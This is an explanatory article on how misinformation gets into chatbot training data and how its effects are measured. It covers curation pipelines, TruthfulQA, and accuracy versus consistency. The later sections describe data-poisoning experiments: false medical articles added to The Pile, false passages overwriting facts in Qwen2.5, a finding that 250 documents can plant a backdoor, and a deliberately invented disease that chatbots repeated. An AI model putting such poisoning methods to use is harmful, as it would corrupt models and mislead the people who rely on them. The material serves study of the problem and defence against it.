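# Curating training data against misinformation in chatbots, and the consistency of their answers

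## How a chatbot learns from internet text, and how falsehoods get in

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude produces its answers with a large language model, a program trained on trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. Most of that text comes from public web pages, some of which contain misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Developers can remove doubtful pages before training, show them to the model less often, label them, or correct the model afterwards. Testing how well each method works is harder than it looks, because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. Someone also has to decide which claims are false, so removing misinformation may introduce the developer's own bias.

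### From a web page to an answer

Coughing hard cannot stop a heart attack, but suppose a wellness blog repeats the long-lived myth that it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages between such a page and a chatbot's answer: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, and release with later updates.

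Companies publish little about their training text, so the early stages are clearest in open projects. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, documents its pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). The web part of the data began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied public web pages since 2007. A blocklist of web addresses removed about 1% of them. Rules about form, such as those against text full of digits or shopping-cart phrases, brought the total removed to 76%, and a filter for English removed another 2.5% of the original pool. About 54 billion documents remained. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. The blog post on coughing gets through if it is in ordinary English and its address is not on the blocklist, and so does a hospital's page explaining that coughing does not work.

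What a model learns also depends on the mix of sources in its training text. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trains its own models on the Olmo 3 text collection, reports that general web pages make up 76% of the collection's tokens (words or pieces of words), scientific PDFs about 14%, and English Wikipedia 0.04%. An encyclopedia article that gets the coughing question right is therefore a very small part of the training text.

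This is the earliest point where a developer can intervene. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) suggest giving extra weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics, and removing or down-weighting medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. A developer can also train a classifier, a program that sorts pages into good and bad, though what it learns depends on the examples it is trained on. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, cautions that a model that has seen misinformation may be better at recognising and rebutting it, so a developer might have to train several versions to find out how much to remove.

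Pretraining comes next, and it is by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal connections so that the token which really did follow gets a higher probability. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this drives down an average penalty,

L = average of −log p(text),

where p(text) is the probability that the model gave to the text in front of it. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that the training text completes "Coughing hard during a heart attack" with "can save you" 70 times in 100 and with "does not help" the other 30. The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives those two endings probabilities of 70% and 30%. A model that put 90% on the true ending would incur a penalty of about 1.64. The formula has no term for truth. True sentences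 gain from it only where they are more common than false ones, or easier to predict from the surrounding text. A developer can work on that surrounding text, for example by putting each document's web address in front of it, so that the model can connect a claim with its source.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, first with example answers and then with rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than 1% as many. During post-training, a developer can include examples that reject the coughing myth or penalise answers that repeat it. Post-training reduces common misconceptions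 and conspiracy theories, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

The finished model then becomes part of a product. ChatGPT, for instance, adds web access and content filters to its underlying models. With web access, the chatbot may find the blog post while answering a user, even if a filter kept it out of the training text. At this stage, a developer can restrict which sites the search draws on, check the draft answer against a trusted database, or attach a warning to medical advice. After release, the developer can keep training the model or connect it to newer collections of facts.

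### Four causes of a false answer

The coughing myth is a *learned misconception*, a falsehood that the model reproduces because people repeat it in the training text. Other false answers look the same to a user but have different origins.

An *invented detail* appears when the model has no usable information and produces something plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for Kalai's own birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced three dates, all wrong. No web page need have contained any of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors of this sort arise in pretraining even when every sentence in the training text is true. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and err_iiv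 is the share that it sorts wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true dates from false ones for people it has hardly read about, and the inequality implies that it will generate errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies only to models that reproduce the statistics of their text, so it wouldn't apply to a model that replied "I don't know" to everything. But most tests give no credit for that reply, so developers who train for high scores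 end up encouraging guesses.

*Outdated knowledge* is a third source of error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, it answers Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer matches the training text, so *HalluLens* would not call it a hallucination, which it defines as output that conflicts with the training text or the user's input. By that definition, a faithfully repeated myth isn't a hallucination either, although people commonly use the word for all of these errors.

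The chatbot may also pick up a false page through *retrieval*, which means looking up documents when the user asks a question. Ferentinos and colleagues describe "data voids", topics on which so little exists that whoever writes about them first becomes the leading source. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately filled one by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania and planting it in blog posts and in preprints, which are papers posted before any review. She recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested the disease, though only after ruling out more likely conditions such as allergies. They included ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft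 Copilot, according to *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

It is less clear how bixonimania got into the chatbots' answers. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a source of training data, but she also notes that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Testing the same models with web search switched off would help show whether the term came from training or from search.

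Curating the training text mainly addresses learned misconceptions. It can also keep a planted page like hers out of pretraining, but it doesn't affect what a search finds later. Filtering also can't add information about events that happened after the text was collected. Removing text may even lead to more invented details, since models tend to guess when they lack information.

### TruthfulQA

The best-known test for learned misconceptions is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers tried an initial batch on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and threw out the questions it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. GPT-3's answers included "Coughing can help stop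 a heart attack" and a warning that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis.

The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant. With a standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 was truthful 37% of the time and the largest, 500 times bigger, only 20%. Lin and colleagues proposed that larger models fit the training text more closely, including its common errors, and called the resulting false answers "imitative falsehoods". To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to make a plain trivia question of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these, so the phrasing of the original questions probably didn't cause their errors.

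Lin and colleagues targeted the largest GPT-3 when they selected questions, which puts it at a disadvantage. On the 380 untested questions, truthfulness still declines as models get larger, though less steeply, and it also declines in a separate family of models that played no part in the selection. The scoring also counts "No comment" as truthful, and small models gave empty replies more often. When only answers that were both true and informative are counted, the largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the smallest, 18% against 14%.

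The pattern did not last. Some models released soon after the test already improved with size. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (January 2025) reported that the strongest model they tried was probably close to human performance, and that larger models now seemed to do better even before post-training. They also found that chatbots still scored well above pretrained-only models of similar general ability, and took this as a sign that post-training improves truthfulness substantially.

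TruthfulQA is a poor way to rank current models. Its questions have been public for years, and Bang and colleagues judge that their presence in training text has saturated the benchmark. They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with a choice between two answers, though they found little sign that models had been exploiting the weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) still picked the right answer in the new version 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. They used six surface features, chiefly the number of negations, which helps because true answers to questions about myths tend to contain a "no" or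 a "not".

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates the test only moderately saturated, since the top models on its leaderboard still differ by 6.7 points, more than measurement error would explain. Leaked questions and surface cues could produce differences of that size too.

### Accuracy and consistency

When Lin and colleagues reworded their questions in 2021, the models' average truthfulness scores hardly changed. This doesn't prove that each answer stayed the same, but it is consistent with a model that has learned a myth and repeats it however the question is worded. In the birthday example, by contrast, the same question got three different answers.

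*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that are true. *Consistency* is the degree to which it gives the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. The table shows how the two combine, using made-up replies to three wordings of the question of whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

| | Mostly true answers | Mostly false answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | "No", "No", "No" | "Yes", "Yes", "Yes" |
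| **Inconsistent** | "No", "No", "Yes" | "Yes", "No", "Yes" |

The model in the top right cell is perfectly consistent and always wrong, so a test that only compares its answers with one another would find no fault. Such a test can catch many invented details, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, but it misses a well-learned myth. Measuring accuracy on a single wording can miss inconsistency. The bottom left model looks perfect if the tester happens to use either of the first two phrasings.

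### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can isolate cause and effect most clearly in small training runs, where they write the text themselves and know exactly how much of it is false. It is unclear whether the results hold for a model thousands of times larger. Adding false documents to a realistic corpus, or removing them, is closer to how chatbots are trained in practice, but each experiment costs much more.

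Tests of finished models show what a model answers and how consistently, but seldom why, because most developers do not disclose their training text. Audits of deployed chatbots record the answers users actually get. Those answers reflect the model, web search and product filters together, and their effects are hard to separate, as in the case of bixonimania. An audit of a filter can show whose pages it discards, but researchers have to train a model to learn how removing those pages changes its answers. Published policies and government rules document what developers and officials decided to count as true or reliable, but not whether the models followed those decisions.

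## Which answer a model prefers when its training text contradicts itself

A model's training text can contain both the coughing myth and its correction. Training doesn't reward truth as such, but it might still favour true claims indirectly. If it does, developers can leave much of the false text in place; otherwise, they have to do more to separate true claims from false ones themselves.

Researchers have variously proposed that a model prefers the claim that is more common, is written more formally, or comes from a kind of author that seems truthful. A newer proposal is that the model's preference depends on how predictable the false versions are. These proposals differ most clearly in how they treat two kinds of falsehood. *Scattered errors* disagree with one another, as when ten blogs give ten different wrong dates for the same battle. A *coherent falsehood* is a set of false statements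 that agree because they follow one rule or story, as when ten blogs describe the same conspiracy. Most of the evidence comes from small models and invented facts.

### The more common claim

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes a "classic view" that a model tends to generate the most frequent statement in its training text, whether or not it is true. On this view, scattered errors do little damage because no single wrong answer becomes common. If 20% of authors give the right answer and the other 80% are split evenly among 100 wrong ones, each wrong answer has a share of 0.8%, and the right answer is 25 times as common as any of them.

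The model benefits from this only if it picks the most likely answer. A chatbot's temperature setting controls how often it chooses less likely words, and near zero it almost always chooses the most likely one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text. In their simplified setting, a model that gives each answer as often as its sources do can never beat the best source. They tested this by training a model on online chess games between players rated 1000 or lower. At a temperature near zero, the model played at about 1500.

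Abreu, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They simulated 100 authors writing about an invented world. Each simulated author knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly after further training on this text. But when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

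Majority voting can't correct a myth that most authors share. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if experts write mostly about what they know and non-experts write less about those subjects. In their simulation, the model was almost perfectly accurate when enough authors were experts of this kind, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. But the non-experts' mistakes seem to have been independent, so the experiment doesn't show that expert text can overcome a shared myth.

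Patterned errors also did more harm than random ones in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). Small models still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers in their training data. Training on a model's own answers, which contain systematic mistakes, led to worse results than training on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy.

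### The more formal text

Models also distinguish between claims that are equally common, so frequency can't fully explain their preferences. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. They continued training LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on equal amounts of both styles, then measured how often it gave the higher probability to each style's version.

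The people described in the texts don't exist, so neither version is true and the model can choose only by style. It preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of test statements and to the social media version in 60.7%. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%, and favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. Phrasing the test statements like a novel made little difference.

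Li and colleagues suspect that models learn this preference because formal text agrees more often with the rest of the training text. To test this, they added neutrally written biographies for some of the invented people, each confirming one version or the other. They then checked which version the models preferred for the people without added biographies. When the biographies confirmed newspapers and novels equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When they confirmed the novels nine times out of ten, the models preferred the novels. Models also came to favour made-up newspapers whose claims other text confirmed, which is relevant to whether they can learn which sources are reliable.

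If this explanation is right, a model is influenced less by scattered errors when they appear in careless writing, and more by a coherent falsehood when it reads like a news report. A set of false documents that confirm one another might even lead the model to treat their style as a sign of reliability. However, Li and colleagues worked with models that had already finished pretraining, so they did not observe the preference forming during that stage.

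### Truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi and colleagues propose that a model sorts authors into groups called personas. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for instance, share many beliefs and a way of writing. A model that recognises the group behind a text can better predict its next claim, even on a new subject.

Researchers tested this by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each invented operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, combining 3 and 2 might give 5 by the true meaning (addition) and 1 by the false one (subtraction). Two simulated authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and a third author used them at most 20% of the time. The model also saw new authors, but only on three of the four operators. On the fourth, it predicted true answers for new authors who had been truthful on the other three and false answers for those who had not.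 In a second version, the original authors were each right about different operators, so they formed no truthful group. The model then predicted false answers even for the most truthful new author.

The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chatbot built on a Meta model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the remaining, unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. They attribute this to a shift towards a truthful persona, but Alpaca may also have learned that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clear effect, lowering that score to 31%.

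Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, put the persona idea into mathematical form. Suppose that a share ρ of passages is truthful throughout and the rest contain random answers. A model that can tell which kind of passage it is reading lowers its penalty on the next fact by up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The saving is about 0.69 when half the passages are truthful but only about 0.06 when 99% are, so the model gains little from learning the distinction when falsehoods are rare. "True" in this setting means the most frequent answer for a subject, so a myth that outnumbers its correction would count as true.

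The theory also requires false statements to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found pairs of events marked "false" in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so the result provides little evidence about whether misinformation clusters.

A model trained on conflicting claims may retain both. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state, regardless of which one it was about to give. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four larger models on conflicting biographies. Compared with models trained on only one version, these models' predictions became less certain in the last few layers, the final steps before an answer. If both answers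 are present, post-training may only need to change which one the model gives, and a different wording of the question could bring out the other.

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| What the model follows | Scattered errors | A coherent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The truth can win even if most statements are wrong | The more common version wins |
| Formal style | Errors in careless writing lose influence | It gains influence if it reads like news or science |
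| Personas | The model can discount authors who are often wrong, but not occasional slips by everyone | The model learns the story as one group's view and repeats it when a question resembles that group's writing |

### An experiment with equal frequency and style

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions had the same format and neither named an author, so frequency, style and personas were unlikely to make the model prefer either one.

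One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. Krestnikov created the random errors by putting a plausible slip into one step, which produced an answer such as 2x + 11. He created the coherent errors by applying the same false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, multiplying only the first term in the brackets gives 2x + 5.

He expected the two kinds to behave differently because of compression. The training penalty, −log p, measures how many bits it takes to encode the text, so reducing the penalty amounts to compressing it. One rule covers all the correct solutions, whereas random slips have no common rule and a model would have to memorise them one by one. But a coherent false rule can be as compact as the true one. Training should therefore favour the truth over random errors, but not over a coherent falsehood.

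The obvious test is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, but this overstates any preference for truth. Say that a problem has four possible wrong answers, all equally likely. A model that has learned the frequencies and has no preference gives 50% to the correct answer and 12.5% to each wrong one. The correct answer beats any single wrong answer every time, and it holds 50/(50 + 12.5) = 80% of the probability that the two share. In the revised version of his paper, Krestnikov therefore counts every possible error:

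share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false)).

In the example, this gives 50/(50 + 4 × 12.5) = 50%, the correct score for a model with no preference. The one-to-one comparison gets worse as the number of possible errors grows. With 17 equally likely errors, it would give such a model a score of about 94%.

The largest models in the main experiment had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In these models, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0%, and it would have been 77.6% if compared with a single wrong answer. When the errors followed coherent false rules, the models showed no preference for the correct answer. Krestnikov repeated the test on a second collection, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, and got similar results at that size.

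| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution shown | Coherent rule, one solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that hasn't mastered the mathematics gives some probability to every possible wrong answer, and those probabilities add up, so the low figures for small models don't show a preference for falsehood. In a related test with no false text, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model reached only 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

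Random errors also lowered accuracy less than coherent ones when the models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained on text with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on text with coherent errors. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for truth, because random errors split the probability among many wrong answers, which can leave the correct answer as the most likely one. The cause matters little to a chatbot's users, who get the right answer either way.

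When the errors were coherent, frequency decided which answer the model preferred. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Each problem had only one wrong answer in this case, so comparing it one-to-one with the correct answer is fair. When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was higher than its frequency. It was 36.1% instead of 20% when each problem appeared once with a correct solution and four times with a wrong one.

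If web text works the same way, a few inconsistent errors matter much less than the balance between a popular myth and its correction. Filtering and reweighting can both change that balance. But Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would get past filters that look for diversity.

### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov also tested errors that vary from problem to problem but follow a hidden pattern. Each wrong answer to a multiplication was the true product plus an offset. The offset came from a fixed table of ten and depended on the last digit of one of the numbers. If the digit 3 corresponded to an offset of 4, for example, 23 × 7 would come out as 165 instead of 161. A model can learn which offset goes with each digit.

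In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share against all possible errors was 43–45% with this pattern, compared with 49–51% with a single false rule and 54–57% with random errors. The share rose to 48–49% when the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn. When the error depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned the rule, and the share was 53–56%, close to the result for random errors. An underlying rule seems to lower the correct answer's share only if the model can learn it.

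At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with the one wrong answer that the pattern produced. A share of 43% therefore doesn't mean that these models preferred the false answer. They may only have been less sure of the correct one. He could not check this because he had deleted the models and saved only probability ratios. The two sets of training text also contained different problems, which makes the comparison less exact.

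Krestnikov tested whether the results carry over to ordinary language by replacing names, dates and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, he used the same replacements throughout, so that every mention of France, for example, would become Norway. Models with up to 86 million parameters ranked the true paragraph above the false one in 46–49% of cases, so they showed no preference for the true one.

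With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but he draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph had eight replaced details, which allowed so many false versions that even a model with no preference would score nearly 100%. Using paragraphs with one replaced detail did not solve the problem, because there were still about 2,800 possible replacements. Even a model trained only on true text gave the correct detail just 5.6% of the probability.

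### Withdrawn claims and open questions

The first version of the paper made stronger claims, including that the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complicated. The correct answer won 46.6% of one-to-one comparisons with one false rule and 88.3% with ten. But when it was measured against all possible errors, its share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The extra rules had mainly increased the number of wrong answers among which the probability was divided.

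Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that the preference appears at every model size. He had also reported that models could prefer coherent errors to the truth, but the wrong answers were slightly shorter, and their length explained the result. He now calls compression an interpretation of his findings, since the experiments did not measure it directly.

The theory does not explain one result. In a series of tests with differently constructed errors, models still preferred the truth to a single false rule. The correct answer's share was 63.0% at 12 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million, although a rule this simple should have left it near 50%. This suggests that training may sometimes filter out a coherent falsehood, but Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule made the difference.

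A model's preference for correct answers over random errors may also depend on its design. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of only 51.2%, while a newer design of nearly the same size gave it 56.8%. The largest models in the study were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such systems. The study's models were also trained from scratch, so the results can't show how false text affects a model that has already learned a great deal.

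Mathematics problems are also a limited stand-in for public controversies. A real myth often conflicts with other text in the model's training data, as the coughing myth does with accounts of how the heart works. Krestnikov tested a similar conflict by adding steps that checked the results of a false rule against other calculations. In the smallest model, the correct answer then won 70.9% of comparisons, up from 47.2%. He did not measure the correct answer's share against all possible errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the checks.

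## What happens when false text is added to the training data

Much of the training text in Krestnikov's experiments was wrong, whereas false pages are a small part of a real web collection. When a developer updates a finished model, the new text also competes with facts the model has already learned. Researchers have tested both cases by deliberately inserting false statements, which is called poisoning, and measuring how the answers change. The damage depends on the amount of false text, but the studies define that amount in different ways.

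### Medical falsehoods in a general collection

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false medical articles to The Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, research papers and other text. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the articles, which averaged 600 tokens. The study covered 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mention these topics.

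The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained one on only the original text and the other six on data in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the articles hadn't covered.

Later runs used lower doses, models with up to 4 billion parameters, and false articles about vaccines. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a 4.8% increase in harmful content at this dose, which was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. The 7% includes any errors that such a small model would have made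 anyway, so it doesn't measure the damage from the false articles.

Alber and colleagues judged harm by reading hundreds of passages written by the poisoned and clean models. These models were not chatbots, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment". Six of the ten openings about vaccines concerned risks, side effects or safety, and these probably drew out more false safety claims than neutral openings would have.

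On five standard medical tests, the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one. The tests use exam-style multiple-choice questions, and one of them, MedMCQA, covers more than 2,000 topics. A model with false information about a handful of subjects can lose only a few points, and only if the false claim is among the answer options. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a much more capable model, after further training on poisoned medical data.

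### Checking the output against known facts

Alber and colleagues tested three common remedies on poisoned models, and none significantly reduced the harmful output. They instructed one model to stick to evidence-based medicine, added a related research abstract before each prompt, and trained another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. They caution that these remedies might work better on models that have learned to follow instructions, which theirs had not.

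They had more success checking the finished text. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements that each link two medical concepts. A program then looks for the closest match to each one in a knowledge graph, here a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts, drawn from research papers. If the graph doesn't contain the relationship, the statement counts as false. For negative statements, the program reverses the result. The graph has no entry for aspirin as a treatment for hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain), so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true.

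The check flagged 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These three figures are enough to work out the rest of the results, here scaled to 1,000 test passages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (715)** | 657 | 58 |
| **Harmless (285)** | 161 | 124 |

The check therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages. This barely affects the main figures because most of the test passages were harmful, but in practice most of a chatbot's medical answers should be harmless. If 7 in 100 passages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in nine flagged passages would actually be harmful.

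### Overwriting facts that a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when a finished model is trained on new text that contradicts its knowledge. They used continual pretraining, in which a developer continues training a finished model to predict the next word in new text, often to keep it up to date. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

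The new text covered 52 well-known facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Each passage gave either the correct answer ("puck") or a plausible wrong one ("ball") and was written in the style of an encyclopedia, news report, forum, social media post or academic paper. The *poison ratio* is the share of passages with the wrong answer.

To find out which answer a model prefers, Churina and colleagues compare the two probabilities:

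ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer).

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 60% and "ball" 20%, the difference between their log probabilities is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −1.1. This measure can reveal a shift towards the false answer before the model starts to give it. But it covers only two answers, so the researchers also sorted the models' written answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous. The table shows how often the models wrote the false answer.

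| Poison ratio | False answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | more than 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

Typically, 25–35% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio, so false answers mainly replaced correct ones. At a ratio of 0.5, the models still gave the false answer less than a third of the time, perhaps because their earlier training favored the truth. At the same ratio, however, the 3-billion-parameter model's average internal preference, judged by the first token of each answer, had already turned towards the false answer.

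*Layer of Truth* stated in a 2025 abstract that "flips occur with minimal poisoned exposure". The later figures support this less well, since fewer than one answer in ten was false when 10% of the passages were false.

Models often switched to the false answer abruptly, after their preference had hardly changed for a long time. When all the passages were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 75 false passages per fact at four passages per step. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, but their appendix lists 1,024 tokens per step, which would make it about a million.

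Some of the switches may have been more gradual than they look, because the regular tests were more than 1,000 steps apart, though the researchers added extra tests around the first switch. If the changes are this sudden, a developer could test an updated model, find nothing wrong, and see it fail after a little more training on the same material.

### Partial recovery

A model that gives a false answer may still retain the true one. Churina and colleagues tested this with *patching*. They ran the same question through a clean and a poisoned version of a model, copied the clean version's internal state at one layer into the poisoned version, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in the later layers and less well when the model strongly preferred the false answer.

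If patching the last few layers restores the correct answer, this is weak evidence that the poisoned model retained the fact, because the state copied from the clean model may already contain most of the answer. Patching is also impractical as a repair, since a developer who still has the clean model can go back to it.

The researchers got more direct evidence by checking the model's top answer at each layer. When they asked which animal runs fastest, one poisoned model's top answer was "cheetah" until about layer 28 of 36 and "tiger" after that. This fits Joshi and colleagues' earlier finding that a model can hold both a true and a false answer internally. But the switch came much earlier for some other questions, in one case at layer 9.

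Training on the false passages also damaged the models more generally. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply, whereas training on unpoisoned text lowered them only modestly. After long training, some models could no longer explain their answers, and one repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. Some of the false answers may therefore have come from models that no longer worked properly. Scores on TruthfulQA mostly changed little, so a developer who relied on that test could have missed the problem.

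### Why the two doses are not comparable

The 0.001% in the medical study and the 10% in *Layer of Truth* are shares of different things. Alber and colleagues measured false text as a share of all the training text, including novels, computer code and court opinions. Churina and colleagues trained only on passages about their 52 facts, so their poison ratio is the share of falsehoods among statements on those subjects. The two figures therefore don't show that medical models are 10,000 times as sensitive, or that a web collection is safe as long as less than 10% of it is false.

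An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a collection of 100 billion tokens contains 1,000 pages on whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and 900 of them repeat the myth that it can. The poison ratio for this question is 0.9, but at 600 tokens per page, the false pages make up only about 0.0005% of the collection.

In the medical study, too, the share of false text on the targeted topics may have been much higher than the overall dose. All 60 topics together appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, so even at a dose of 0.5%, the false articles could have been a substantial part of a model's training text on its targeted topics. To compare the studies properly, researchers would have to count the true and false passages on each subject.

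It is also unclear whether the share of false text matters more than the number of documents. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 false articles, which assumes that the share needed stays the same as the training data grows. But the British government's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. That experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger. Ordinary text contains little or nothing that would counteract such a trigger, but it contains many true claims about vaccines that could counteract a false one, so spreading a false claim may take a different number of documents.

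### State media in open training collections

Researchers invented the falsehoods for these experiments. They can also use state media to study the effect of persuasive text that is already in real training data. Much of this material is accurate or a matter of opinion, so its share of the data doesn't measure the amount of misinformation.

Waight and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for material coordinated by the Chinese state. They compared its 189.5 million documents with state-scripted articles and articles from an official Communist Party study app, and counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with them. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. They calculate that this is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among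 documents that mentioned certain party meetings, the share that matched reached 24%.

Waight and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama-2-13b on state-scripted articles to test the effect on its answers. They then asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After only 6,400 articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in roughly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Training on general text from CulturaX also caused a shift, though a smaller one, so some of the effect may come from additional training on Chinese text of any kind.

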